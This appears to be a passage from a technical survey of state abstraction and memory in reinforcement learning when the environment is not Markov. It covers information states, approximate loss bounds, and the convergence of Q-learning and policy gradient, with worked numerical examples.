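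Hutter answers the objection by arguing that the theorem changes what a learning algorithm should look for. If the designer supplies a collection of feature maps, at least one of which groups histories with similar Q-values, the algorithm doesn't have to test whether a map makes the process Markov. For any map, the agent can estimate an averaged MDP by counting how often each action in each state led to each reward and next state. These frequencies approach p if the agent keeps taking every action in every state at a rate that doesn't fall to 0 and the process is regular enough for long-run averages to settle. The weights are then how often the agent's behaviour produced each history. Because groups of histories have to recur, rather than single histories, an agent can meet this premise in a single unbroken run.

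Choosing between maps is harder because an agent can solve the Bellman equation exactly for any averaged MDP, even one that puts all histories in a single state. A bad map therefore causes no visible inconsistency. Hutter proposes comparing maps with one another and preferring the coarser one if merging two states of the finer map leaves the Q-values and the optimal policy unchanged. With unlimited data, an exhaustive search using this comparison finds an exact map with the fewest states, provided the collection of maps contains an exact one.

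With limited data, the comparison can mislead. Before the 100-press lock opens for the first time, the agent has seen only rewards of 0, so its estimated Q-values are 0 under every map. Merging all the states doesn't change these estimates, so the comparison favors the single-state map. Hutter concedes that nobody had yet developed an algorithm that learns such maps with a regret or PAC guarantee. Seven years later, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* still describes its contribution on this point as a series of ideas that lay the foundations for such algorithms.

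*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based RL* (2015) notes that some earlier bounds for choosing a grouping from data grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans, while another depends on the total size of all the candidate state spaces. For the paper's purposes, the bound that depends on total size is no better than always choosing the finest grouping. If one candidate is the history itself, that bound is as large as the one for the history MDP. The paper's own algorithm starts from two groupings, one of which refines the other, and its guarantee depends only on the better one.

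Jong and Stone write in their slides that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". They suggest finding groupings on easy tasks and reusing them on hard ones, and Walsh and colleagues extend this idea to all five conditions. Their method solves a sample of small problems, records which features of the state mattered in any of them, and ignores the remaining features in a new problem. Finding the groupings takes a "daunting" amount of time, according to Walsh and colleagues, because it requires the optimal values of the sample problems, but it may be worthwhile if many similar problems follow. The new problem has to resemble the sample, and universal bounds don't provide that information about the environment.

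Designers can also use a weaker standard than the Markov property. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for a shorter summary of the history with which an agent built on a large language model still performs well, without changing the model. The summary does not have to be Markov, and the search does not require access to the environment's probabilities. Because the summary is chosen to suit one agent, it might leave out information that a different agent needs.

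### Lumpability as a modelling choice

Researchers who need a Markov state for a proof often enlarge the state instead, until the condition holds. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) does this for factories and for language models that reason in many steps. In both cases, the final result may be the only thing that can be checked, and Emadi asks how many results one has to check to learn whether an early step went wrong.

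The analysis uses a feature map that reduces detailed sensor readings to a quality grade, such as "within specification", "marginal" or "defective". For a language model, the map reduces the text to its meaning. Emadi assumes lumpability, which here means that items with the same grade have the same chances of each grade at the next stage. This could easily be false, since two marginal items from different batches of material may fare differently later. Emadi calls lumpability "a modeling choice" and explains that, if it fails, one can add context to the state until it holds, though this makes the abstract space larger. In the factory, one would add the batch to the grade, then perhaps the machine, and if necessary the item's whole history.

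Apart from the larger space, a long delay before the result also makes early steps harder to judge. In Emadi's main theorem, a number η between 0 and 1 limits how much of the statistical difference between a good and a bad early step can survive each later stage. With k stages to go, one has to check at least a constant divided by η^k Δ² results, where Δ² measures the initial difference. If the constant is 1 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results can be enough only for steps up to about 110 stages before the end when η = 0.9, or about 32 stages when η = 0.7.

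The difference shrinks because items with different grades can end up with the same grade at the next stage. If the state is the item's whole history, the factory is the same but this merging can't happen, since two different histories never lead to the same next history. Then η = 1, and the bound is a constant divided by Δ² for every step, however early. The bound is still true, but it no longer shows that early steps are harder to judge, which was the point of the theorem. Adding context guarantees the Markov premise but can remove the overlap between states that makes the theorem informative. Emadi recognises that lumpability can always be arranged, so the interesting question is how much the resulting states mix.

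Emadi also allows for a smaller state that is only approximately lumpable. If the true probability of any event at each stage differs by at most δ from the probability predicted from the grades, the bound on the difference between the final results of a good and a bad early step grows by at most 2kδ over k stages. For 50 stages, this adds 0.1 when δ = 0.001 and 1 when δ = 0.01. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so in the second case the bound no longer rules anything out.

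## Information states and the cost of approximating them

Grouping histories by their optimal Q-values can give very few states, but an agent that doesn't know the Q-values can't check the grouping. An information state has to meet two conditions that concern only the next step. For every history h and action a, the summary φ(h) must predict the average next reward as well as h does, and it must predict its own next value as well as h does:

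E[r | h, a] = E[r | φ(h), a]

Pr(φ(h′) | h, a) = Pr(φ(h′) | φ(h), a)

Here h′ is the history one step later. These are the conditions for a bisimulation, except that only the average reward has to match. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) proves that solving the Bellman equation over such summaries gives the same optimal values as solving it over histories, and also gives a policy that is optimal after every history.

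### Where the definition comes from and what it excludes

In automata theory, Nerode (1958) treated a system's state as the information about the past needed to determine its outputs from its inputs. A controller can use a smaller summary of the past, because it needs only the information that affects its costs. Striebel's *Sufficient statistics in the optimum control of stochastic systems* (1965) dealt with such summaries for systems with a hidden state, and Kwakernaak informally defined an information state in the same year. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Witsenhausen's *Some Remarks on the Concept of State* (1976) hinted that a state should be a summary sufficient for evaluating performance.

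Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 definition of an information state requires that the agent can compute the new summary of the history from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. Subramanian and colleagues show that this is enough for a Bellman equation if the summary also predicts the reward and the next observation. The update rule alone is not enough, since even a constant summary has an update rule.

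The whole history is "always a trivial information state," as Subramanian and colleagues put it, because setting φ(h) = h makes the two sides of each condition identical in any environment. They add that an information state is useful in practice only if it has few possible values, but their definition doesn't limit the number.

Requiring the same prediction rules at every step doesn't exclude the history either, because the history MDP puts all finite histories into one set, where a single rule covers every step. Subramanian and colleagues list the history as their only example that fails this requirement, but they keep histories of different lengths in separate spaces. Time-invariance therefore excludes something only when combined with a limit on size.

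Whether a small information state exists depends on the system. For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the estimated state is enough, so a controller that steers by position and velocity needs two numbers however long it runs. For nonlinear systems, the belief may be a curve that no fixed number of values can describe. Charalambous (1998), in *Finite-Dimensionality of Information States in Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems*, uses algebraic methods to determine in advance whether there is a controller that needs to track only finitely many numbers.

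### Beliefs and predictions

A machine is either good or worn. Each time it runs, a good machine has a 10% chance of becoming worn, and a worn one stays worn. It then produces an item, which is faulty 5% of the time if the machine is good and 40% of the time if it is worn.

Suppose an agent starts with a good machine, runs it once and sees a faulty item. Before looking at the item, it gives a probability of 0.1 to "worn". Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each condition by the chance of a faulty item under that condition:

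worn: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040

good: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

Dividing by the total of 0.085 gives a new belief of 0.47 that the machine is worn. A sound item would have given a belief of 0.07, and a second faulty item would raise the belief from 0.47 to 0.90. After 20 items there are about a million possible sequences of sound and faulty items, but the agent only has to store one number, its current belief.

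The agent has to know the three percentages to calculate that number. Predictive state representations, which Littman and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, avoid hidden states by storing the probabilities of future observations. Here the agent needs to store only the probability that the next item is faulty if the machine runs again, which is 0.23 after one faulty item. This probability contains the same information as the belief, because the belief can be calculated from it and the percentages, but anyone with a record of items can estimate the probability by counting. Subramanian and colleagues point out that these representations predict observations but not necessarily rewards.

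Shalizi and Moore's causal states are the smallest summary of the past that keeps every prediction about the future. *Topology, Convergence, and Reconstruction of Predictive States* (Loomis and Crutchfield, 2021) proves that these states are well defined for every stationary and ergodic process, roughly one whose statistics don't drift and can all be seen in one long run. The probability of a future given a past is the limit of its probability given longer and longer stretches of that past. With enough data, an observer can approximate the states as closely as desired.

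The theorem doesn't limit the number of states, and it covers processes that an observer watches without acting. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour, so the record it produces is usually not stationary.

An agent may not need to predict everything it observes. If a television is playing in the room and has no effect on the reward, a causal state still has to track the programme. An information state can leave the programme out, because it has to predict only the reward and its own next value.

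### How much reward an approximate summary can lose

Now suppose nobody looks at the items, so the agent can learn the machine's condition only by stopping to inspect it. Subramanian and colleagues use a maintenance problem of this kind to show that an information state can be simpler than a belief. After k runs since the machine was last known to be good, it is still good with probability 0.9ᵏ. The count k can therefore serve as the information state, and the agent can track it without knowing the 0.9. But k has no upper limit, so a finite table has to treat all large counts as the same, which is only an approximation.

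An approximate information state comes with a model that gives predicted rewards r̂ and predicted probabilities P̂ for the next summary. For every history and action, r̂ is within ε of the true average reward and P̂ is within δ of the true distribution of the next summary, so smaller values of ε and δ mean a better approximation. The simplest of several ways to measure the distance between P̂ and the true distribution is to add up the absolute differences between their probabilities, which gives twice the usual total variation distance.

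Let V̂ be the optimal values in this model, and let D be the largest gap between its optimal Q-values and the true ones. The reward prediction adds at most ε to the gap. The errors in P̂ change the average next value by at most δ/2 times the span of V̂, the difference between its largest and smallest values. The next values themselves are off by at most D. Together,

D ≤ ε + γδ span(V̂)/2 + γD, and hence D ≤ (ε + γδ span(V̂)/2) / (1 − γ).

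The same steps show that the model's best policy earns within D of what the model predicts for it. The policy therefore loses at most 2D compared with the best use of the whole history. If the true and predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span of V̂ is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)².

The constants agree with those in Subramanian and colleagues, whose formula multiplies the second term by the span of the rewards. Anyone who measures δ by the usual total variation distance has to double that term. The bound improves on an earlier one by Abel and colleagues, which grew with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

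The policy bound is only twice the bound on the Q-values, whereas the bound in Hutter's theorem about grouping by Q-values has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ). Hutter's averaged model may mispredict the return of the policy derived from it. An approximate information state predicts rewards and transitions for every action, so its model gives nearly correct values for every policy that uses the summary.

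To apply the bound to the machine, suppose a run earns 1 if the machine is good when the run starts and 0 if it is worn. An inspection takes one step and earns nothing. If the machine turns out to be worn, a repair takes another step, earns nothing and makes it good again. With γ = 0.9, the best policy inspects after every five runs and has a value of about 7.0.

Suppose the agent counts only up to K and treats all higher counts as K. At K, the true chance that the machine is good could be anything from almost 0 to 0.9ᴷ. If the model sets this chance to half of 0.9ᴷ, the predicted reward is off by at most ε = 0.9ᴷ/2. The probability of each of the two inspection results is also off by at most 0.9ᴷ/2, and these errors sum to at most δ = 0.9ᴷ.

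| K | Values of the summary | ε | δ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 53 | 0 |
| 22 | 24 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 44 | 46 | 0.0048 | 0.0097 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 66 | 68 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0 |

The summary has one value for each count from 0 to K and one for a machine the agent has found to be worn. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is trivial for K = 6 and nearly trivial for K = 22. But the agent loses nothing with K = 6, because the model's best policy inspects after five runs. The bound is smaller if we use the actual span of V̂, which is about 1.3 rather than 10. For K = 44, it falls from 0.97 to 0.21.

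The bound also doesn't give the number of values a summary needs to reach a given accuracy. A general way to get a finite set of beliefs is to round them to a grid of points whose entries are multiples of 1/n. Subramanian and colleagues cite a rule that rounds every belief over m hidden states to a grid point within about m/(2n) of it. With ten hidden states and an accuracy of 0.01, n is 500 and the grid has about 6 × 10¹⁸ points.

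*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) extends the approach to systems where the designer guards against the worst possible disturbance instead of averaging over disturbances. It too proves a bound on the loss, and it lists the trade-off between computational tractability and accuracy as an open question.

### The same bound for a learned summary and for the full history

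If the summary is the whole history, and r̂ and P̂ are the environment's own averages and probabilities, then ε = δ = 0. By the bound, an agent that solves the exact problem loses nothing, which is true in every environment. For the machine, the errors are small at K = 66 because of how machines wear out. In an environment where something that happened 67 steps ago determined the reward, the same summary could have a large ε, and the bound would no longer rule out a large loss.

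Zero error also requires knowing the true probabilities. An agent that has to learn them can still make large errors when its model takes the whole history as input, because in a single unbroken run it sees the outcome of each history only once. Its predictions for new histories depend on how the model generalises from old ones.

Subramanian and colleagues propose learning the summary together with r̂ and P̂ by minimising a weighted average of the squared errors, λε² + (1 − λ)δ². In their theorem, however, ε and δ are the largest errors over all histories, and training can only measure errors at histories the agent has visited. On the blank-screen lock with a 100-press code, a constant summary that always predicts a reward of 0 has zero measured error until the lock first opens. Its true ε is 1, because after 99 correct presses one more gives a reward of 1, so the guarantee is worthless even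 though the summary fits the data perfectly.

### When memory helps in an MDP

In an MDP, an agent that sees the full state doesn't need memory. But practical systems usually compress a large state into a few features, which may not be Markov. *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes* (Patil, Mahajan and Precup, 2024) studies what an agent gains in this situation by remembering earlier states and actions.

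The example has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and three actions. Each action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and state 3 carries a large penalty. The only action certain to avoid state 3 at the next step is action 0 in state 0, action 1 in state 2, and action 2 in state 3. A feature map that sorts the four states into two groups lets the agent choose only one action for each group, so an agent that starts in state 3 can't choose the safe action in all three of these states.

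With memory, one bit per step is enough for an agent that knows where it started to keep track of its exact state. Its previous state and action leave only two states it might now be in, and the bit can identify which one it is.

If states 0 and 1 form one group and states 2 and 3 the other, a memoryless agent that starts in state 0, 1 or 2 can avoid state 3 by taking action 0 in the first group and action 1 in the second. This contradicts the broader claim by Patil and colleagues that no map into two groups can keep a memoryless agent out of state 3. Their example supports the claim only if the agent starts in state 3.

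Their bound on the loss has the same form as the bound for histories in general, except that the summary must approximately predict the MDP's next state instead of its own next value. To test this, they added a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size memory at every step, to a standard learning algorithm and trained the network to keep both errors small. On six simulated control tasks, including walking robots, the combined algorithm learned faster and reached higher final rewards than the alternatives they tried.

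They also note that the bound applies to attention mechanisms, which pick out relevant parts of a long record, even if nobody trains them to predict rewards and states. In that case, ε and δ "may be arbitrarily large". The theorem holds for any summary, so choosing a particular architecture doesn't by itself provide a guarantee.

### What "minimal" means in minimal Markovization

In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest exact memory in a restricted class of POMDPs. In this class, the visible part of the process is itself an MDP whose transitions don't depend on the hidden part. Each visible transition rearranges the possible hidden values in a fixed way.

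The shell game is a simple case. A ball is under one of three cups, and the agent sees every move but not the ball. One move swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, and another shifts every cup one place along, with the last moving to position 1. If the ball starts in position 1, a swap followed by a shift takes it to position 3, while a shift followed by a swap takes it back to position 1. So the agent can't track the ball just by counting the moves of each kind, but it doesn't have to remember the whole sequence. It can update the ball's position after every move, which needs a memory with three possible values.

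Some hidden values may not need to be remembered separately. For each observation, the method of Zhang and colleagues first groups the hidden values that give the same reward for every action. It then splits any group in which some visible transition sends two members to different groups, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. The result is "minimal" in the sense that it is the coarsest grouping, made separately for each observation, that preserves every reward and every next group. In one test, the method reduced 216 states to 25.

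A grouping that only has to preserve the best action may be even coarser. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite memory can be smaller if the agent can reach every group at the observation with the most groups and no two of those groups share a best action.

The lock with the blank screen doesn't meet the restrictions, because a wrong press sends every level to 0, and a rearrangement can't merge hidden values. The agent must also know which group it starts in. Otherwise its information state is a probability distribution over the groups, and memory with one value per group is not always enough.

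An agent also cannot always discover the groups from recorded data. Zhang and colleagues construct two processes that have different groups but produce identical records, because the agent that generated the records never took the action that would distinguish the processes. Their learning method assumes that the agent can restore the same hidden state and test it repeatedly.

They compared several kinds of memory on a task similar to the shell game, using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice:

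| What the agent used as memory | States when it had to decide | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of each kind of loop | 267 | 54% |
| The complete sequence of loops | 1,005 | 69% |
| The minimal group | 3 | 100% |

The complete sequence contains everything the minimal group does, so a perfect policy exists for either agent. The agent with the complete sequence did worse because it had to learn about far more states from the same amount of experience. The agent with the minimal group also had 216 extra interactions for calibration, using diagnostic tests that the simulator provided.

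### What compression gains if the history is already sufficient

In *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity*, Xu (2026) calls a summary of the history Bellman-sufficient if it determines which actions are available, how it is updated, and, for each environment the agent might be in, the probabilities of the next observation and the resulting loss. The full history always meets this definition, so Xu describes compression as optional and asks what benefit it brings.

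One benefit of a Bellman-sufficient summary is a smaller calculation. Xu proves that the Bellman recursion gives the same result over the summary as over histories, provided that the costs and later values also depend only on the summary.

The other possible gain concerns information. Xu's upper bounds on regret include a term for learning a chosen target, such as the identity of the best action. A summary never contains more information about the target than the history does, and it may contain less. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments with fixed but unknown success rates. In any one candidate environment, the chance of success depends only on the treatment, so even a constant summary is Bellman-sufficient. But an agent that remembered only a constant could never learn which treatment is better, because the constant contains no information about that.

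Xu therefore warns that a summary with less information helps only if the calculations for both the upper and the lower bound remain valid on it. The lower bound requires the summary to determine the agent's probabilities for the target, and any summary that does so contains exactly as much information about the target as the history. For the treatments, the counts of successes and failures are such a summary, so they contain as much information about which treatment is better as the full sequence of results.

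Choosing a narrower target can still reduce the amount to be learned. Suppose a lock has one of 1,024 equally likely codes and, independently, one of eight equally likely serial numbers that have no effect on how it works. Identifying the whole environment takes 13 bits of information, while identifying only the code takes 10. This three-bit reduction is the same whether the agent's state is a summary or the full history.

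## What Q-learning and policy gradient converge to when the state is not Markov

Most practical agents don't store the whole history, and what they do keep is rarely an exact information state. They keep an agent state z of fixed size and update it at every step from its old value, the latest action and the latest observation:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The last four frames of a video game and the memory of a recurrent neural network are both agent states. These states can recur, so an agent can run Q-learning on them as if they were Markov. The Q-values then often converge, but determining whether the resulting policy is good is a separate and much harder problem.

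### A game that rewards alternation

A game has two buttons, A and B, and no display. A press earns 1 if it differs from the previous press and −1 if it repeats it. With γ = 0.9, an agent that remembers its last press can earn 1 every time, for a return of 10. An agent with no memory has only two deterministic policies, "always A" and "always B". Each earns 1 at most once and −1 on every later press, so its return is at best −8. Pressing at random earns 0 on average.

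*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses an equivalent example, in which two hidden states look identical to the agent. A random policy beats every deterministic policy that uses the same observations, and increasing the rewards widens the gap without limit. This cannot happen in an MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

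Singh and colleagues also prove what Q-learning converges to in a POMDP when the agent uses its current observation z as the state. The agent must follow a fixed exploration policy that gives every action a positive probability, and the hidden state must keep returning to all its values. The step sizes must meet the usual conditions and never increase. With probability 1, the Q-values then converge to the solution of

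Q(z, a) = Σₛ w(s | z, a) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_z′ p(z′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

where w(s | z, a) is how often, in the long run, the hidden state is s when the agent takes action a after observing z. This is the Bellman equation of an averaged MDP like Hutter's, with weights that come from the exploration policy.

Suppose the agent explores the game by pressing A 70% of the time. The previous press was then A 70% of the time, so pressing A earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average and pressing B earns 0.4. Q-learning converges to Q(B) = 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 4 and Q(A) = 3.2. The learned policy always presses B, with a predicted return of 4 and an actual return of at most −8. If the agent instead explores by pressing B 70% of the time, it learns to always press A.

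In an MDP, the exploration policy has no effect on the limit as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In a POMDP, it can determine which policy the agent learns. The goal is also less clear in a POMDP. Singh and colleagues give an example in which no stationary policy maximises the value of every observation at once, because making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

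Adding regularisation to Q-learning lets it learn random policies but changes the objective. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) tests this on a POMDP with four hidden states and two observations. Over 25 runs of 100,000 steps, the Q-values converged to the limit the theory predicts, but that limit still depended on the exploration policy.

### Convergence needs only stable averages

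Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence without assuming that the environment is a POMDP. The agent must try every state-action pair infinitely often, and the average cost and next-state frequencies that follow each pair must converge. With a step size of about 1/n on the nth try of a pair, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones for an MDP that has the limiting average costs as its costs and the limiting frequencies as its transition probabilities.

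A single unbroken run with the history as the state fails the first requirement. But a constant agent state can easily meet all three, as it does in the alternation game, so convergence is weak evidence that an agent state is useful.

Kara and Yüksel illustrate this with a machine that breaks down whenever there is a disturbance. A repair works only if there is no disturbance at that step. A disturbance starts with probability 0.1 and continues to the next step with probability 0.6. Each step with a broken machine costs 1.5, each repair costs 1, and γ = 0.7.

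An agent that sees only whether the machine is working learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent also remembers the machine's condition one step earlier, it learns to wait until the machine has been broken for two steps, and the cost falls to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a new breakdown means there was a disturbance one step ago, so an immediate repair would fail 60% of the time.

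Neither state is Markov, and the convergence theorem applies to both, but it doesn't bound how far either policy is from the best one. Similarly, the learning algorithm in *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) converges in a non-Markov environment for any fixed update rule f, but the paper's results about choosing f assume a POMDP with finitely many hidden states.

### When Q-learning finds the true Q-values

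*On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) gives a condition that makes the limit correct. All histories that share a state must have the same optimal Q-values. If rewards are bounded and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning then converges to those values, and the exploration policy no longer affects the limit.

To see why the condition is sufficient, let F_h be the operation that replaces each Q-value with its average update target after history h. In an MDP, F_h is the same for all histories that share a state, but here it can differ on every visit. The true Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation after every history, so every F_h leaves them unchanged. Each F_h also shrinks the distance between any other set of Q-values and the true ones to at most γ times what it was. All the operations therefore move the Q-values toward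 the same point, and the order in which the agent encounters them doesn't matter.

The condition is also necessary for finding the true Q-values, because a table with one entry per action in each state can't hold two different values for the same action. In the alternation game, the optimal Q-values are 8 for A and 10 for B if the last press was A, and the reverse if it was B. Q-learning with a constant state still converges, but to values that are wrong in both cases.

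Majeed and Hutter test the theorem in an environment that no finite set of hidden states can describe. It accepts a correct key with a probability p that depends on the share of keys it has accepted in the entire history. With γ = 0.9, the correct key in the starting state gives a reward of 2.1 − 1.8p. The next state is worth 3 if the environment accepts the key and 1 if it doesn't. The Q-value is therefore

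2.1 − 1.8p + 0.9 [3p + (1 − p)] = 3

whatever p is. Q-learning's estimates, averaged over 50 runs, converged to the correct values. However, the rewards in this example cancel the effect of p by design, and there is no reason to expect such exact cancellation in practice.

The proof needs the Q-values within a state to be exactly equal. If they differ even slightly, the operations F_h no longer share a fixed point, and successive updates can move the table towards different values. Majeed and Hutter leave the approximate case open, noting that it is a kind of function approximation, with which Q-learning can diverge.

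### Windows and filter stability

A window of recent observations and actions can be nearly as good as the whole history if older information soon stops mattering. This is called filter stability ("filter" is another word for the belief state). The filter is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state converge to the same beliefs as they see the same actions and observations.

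Kara and Yüksel consider Q-learning with a window of the last N actions and N + 1 observations. If costs are at most c, the expected extra cost of the learned policy, compared with the best use of the whole history, is at most

(2c / (1 − γ)) Σₜ γᵗ Lₜ

Here Lₜ is the expected sum of the absolute differences between two beliefs at the end of a window, under whichever policy makes it largest. One belief takes account of everything before the window, while the other starts the window with the long-run distribution of hidden states under the exploration policy.

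Their review *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) includes a condition under which these differences shrink. Define the overlap of two distributions as the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let δ_T be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action, and let δ_O be the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. The expected difference between the beliefs then shrinks at each step by a factor of at least

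α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

if α is below 1 and the second observer's starting belief doesn't rule out anything that the first considers possible. Since two beliefs can differ by at most 2, Lₜ is at most 2αᴺ, and the bound on the extra cost becomes 4cαᴺ/(1 − γ)².

For example, suppose a radio channel is either clear or noisy and switches with probability 1/4 at each step. Messages fail 5% of the time when the channel is clear and 40% when it is noisy. Then δ_T = 0.5, δ_O = 0.65 and α = 0.675. With two actions, costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bounds are as follows.

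| N | Possible windows | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million | 7.9 |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹² | 0.15 |
| 30 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.003 |

The total cost can't exceed 10, so the bound for N = 10 guarantees very little. The bound shrinks quickly as N increases, but the table of Q-values grows even faster. On the blank-screen lock, α = 1, so the condition doesn't guarantee any forgetting.

### A regret bound for any agent state

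Dong and colleagues allow small differences between the Q-values in a state without assuming that the environment is a POMDP. Their agent uses Q-learning, modified to add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its planning horizon grows in proportion to t^(1/5) as it gains experience.

The bound depends on the distortion Δ, the largest difference between the optimal Q-values of the same action after two histories that share an agent state. Δ is the maximum over all planning horizons of at least τ, where τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent state. After any history, this policy's average reward over T steps must be within τ/T of its long-run average. τ must be finite, which rules out locks that jam.

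In the long run, the agent's average reward is at most 4Δ below that of the best policy over whole histories. In some environments, every policy that uses only the agent state falls at least Δ below that best policy, so a better algorithm could improve only the factor of 4. Some standard planning methods can lose about τΔ.

When Δ = 0, the regret after T steps is at most of order

(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5) + SA T^(1/5) + τ⁵

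up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of agent states and A the number of actions. The number of environment states doesn't appear. With rewards between 0 and 1, SA = 100 and τ = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per step falls below the trivial value of 1 after about three million steps and below 0.1 after about 3 × 10¹¹.

If the agent state is the whole history, Δ is 0 but S is infinite, so the bound is vacuous. A constant agent state has S = 1, but in the alternation game, with rewards rescaled to 0 and 1, Δ is 1 and the guarantee that the loss is at most 4 is trivial. An agent state that records the last press has S = 2 and Δ = 0. The theorem is informative only when the agent state is both small and accurate, as this one is.

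Kara and Yüksel object that Δ is a worst case over all histories that share a state. In a POMDP, filter stability usually makes errors small only on average, so a few unlikely histories can keep Δ large even when a window works well.

Dong and colleagues test their agent on a simulated service station, where each arriving customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last twelve had a long wait. The agent state records only whether a customer is present.

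Always using fast service earns the maximum average of $0.50 per step. Over 200 simulations, the agent gradually learned to earn more than slow service earns. Two simpler agents stuck with slow service, although one occasionally tried fast service. Occasional fast service hardly changes the longest of twelve waits, so trying it now and then doesn't reveal the benefit of always using it.

### Adding a clock

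An agent can also play the alternation game well without remembering its last press if it has a clock that shows whether the step is odd or even. It can press A on even steps and B on odd ones, and lose at most the first press. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) study such policies in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*. Their algorithm keeps a separate table for each of L phases, which is equivalent to adding the time modulo L to the agent state. They prove that it converges if the exploration policy has period L and the agent keeps trying every action in every state and phase.

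A periodic policy, which cycles through a fixed number of decision rules, can do without much of the memory that a stationary policy needs. In one maze, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor of length 2n. A stationary policy that acts on a window of recent observations needs to remember more than 2n steps, whereas a policy with period 3 reaches the goal for every n. A longer period isn't always better, because a policy with period 3 generally can't be written as one with period 4. In another example, the best policy that uses the full history earns 10, while the best policies that use only the current observation earn 4.02 with period 1, 7.48 with period 3, 6.18 with period 4 and 8.81 with period 5.

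Q-learning may not find a good periodic policy even when one exists. Sinha and colleagues ran their algorithm on a POMDP with six hidden states and two observations, using three exploration policies for each period and 25 runs for each policy.

| Period | Best deterministic policy | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.633 | 0, 1.064 and 2.633 |
| 2 | 6.793 | 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532 |

With period 2, the Q-values converged close to the predicted limit under all three exploration policies. The policies that led to 6.793 and 0.532 used the same probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, but in opposite phases. Exploring with equal probabilities throughout gave 1.064 for both periods, because without periodic exploration the algorithm learned the same values in both phases.

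Sinha and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best policy that uses the whole history. The bound has the same form as the one for approximate information states. It doesn't go to 0 as L grows, because a clock can't supply information that the agent state has discarded.

### Policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods don't need Q-values. They adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that increases its expected return J(θ). Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, derive this direction for environments that may depend on the entire history. Their agent learns both how to update its agent state and how to act on it. For an episode of H steps,

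∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π_θ(zₜ, aₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)]

where Rₜ is the total reward from step t to the end, and π_θ is the probability of the new agent state and action.

The policy gradient formula doesn't require the Markov property. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's probabilities and the environment's, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's part doesn't depend on θ and drops out of the gradient, so the agent can estimate the gradient from complete episodes without knowing the environment's probabilities. This avoids Q-learning's problem because Rₜ is the actual return, not one reward plus an estimated value for an ambiguous state.

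Suppose an agent with no memory plays the alternation game and presses A with probability p. Its average reward per press is −(1 − 2p)², which is highest at p = 1/2, so pressing at random is the best stationary policy without memory. Policy gradient moves towards this policy, but ordinary Q-learning can't learn it.

For their convergence theorem, Kar and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, that the first and second derivatives of log π_θ are bounded, and that changing θ never changes which choices are possible. After K episodes, the average squared length of the gradient is then at most of order H^3.5/√K, up to logarithmic factors. The policy therefore approaches a stationary point, where small changes to θ barely affect the return. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the return there is high, and Kar and colleagues leave the conditions for global optimality to future work.

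A stationary point can be far from optimal even when the agent has enough memory. Suppose the agent in the alternation game has an agent state with two values, which is enough to remember the last press. If it starts by updating that state at random and pressing at random, the gradient is 0. Learning to remember the last press doesn't change the expected reward while the agent's presses don't depend on the state, and making the presses depend on the state doesn't change it while the state is random. Noise in the gradient estimates would probably move the agent away from this point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

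On the 100-press lock, an agent that counts its presses and chooses each one at random has a gradient of length below 10⁻²⁹. It is effectively at a stationary point, although it opens the lock only about once in 10³⁰ episodes.

Kar and colleagues compared their method with two methods that learn approximate information states. They used two navigation tasks, a medical treatment task, a machine repair task and a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees only velocities. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. They compared the best policy from each run, and their method had the highest median performance on all five tasks. The competing methods used their published standard settings, so tuning them for each task might have narrowed the gap.

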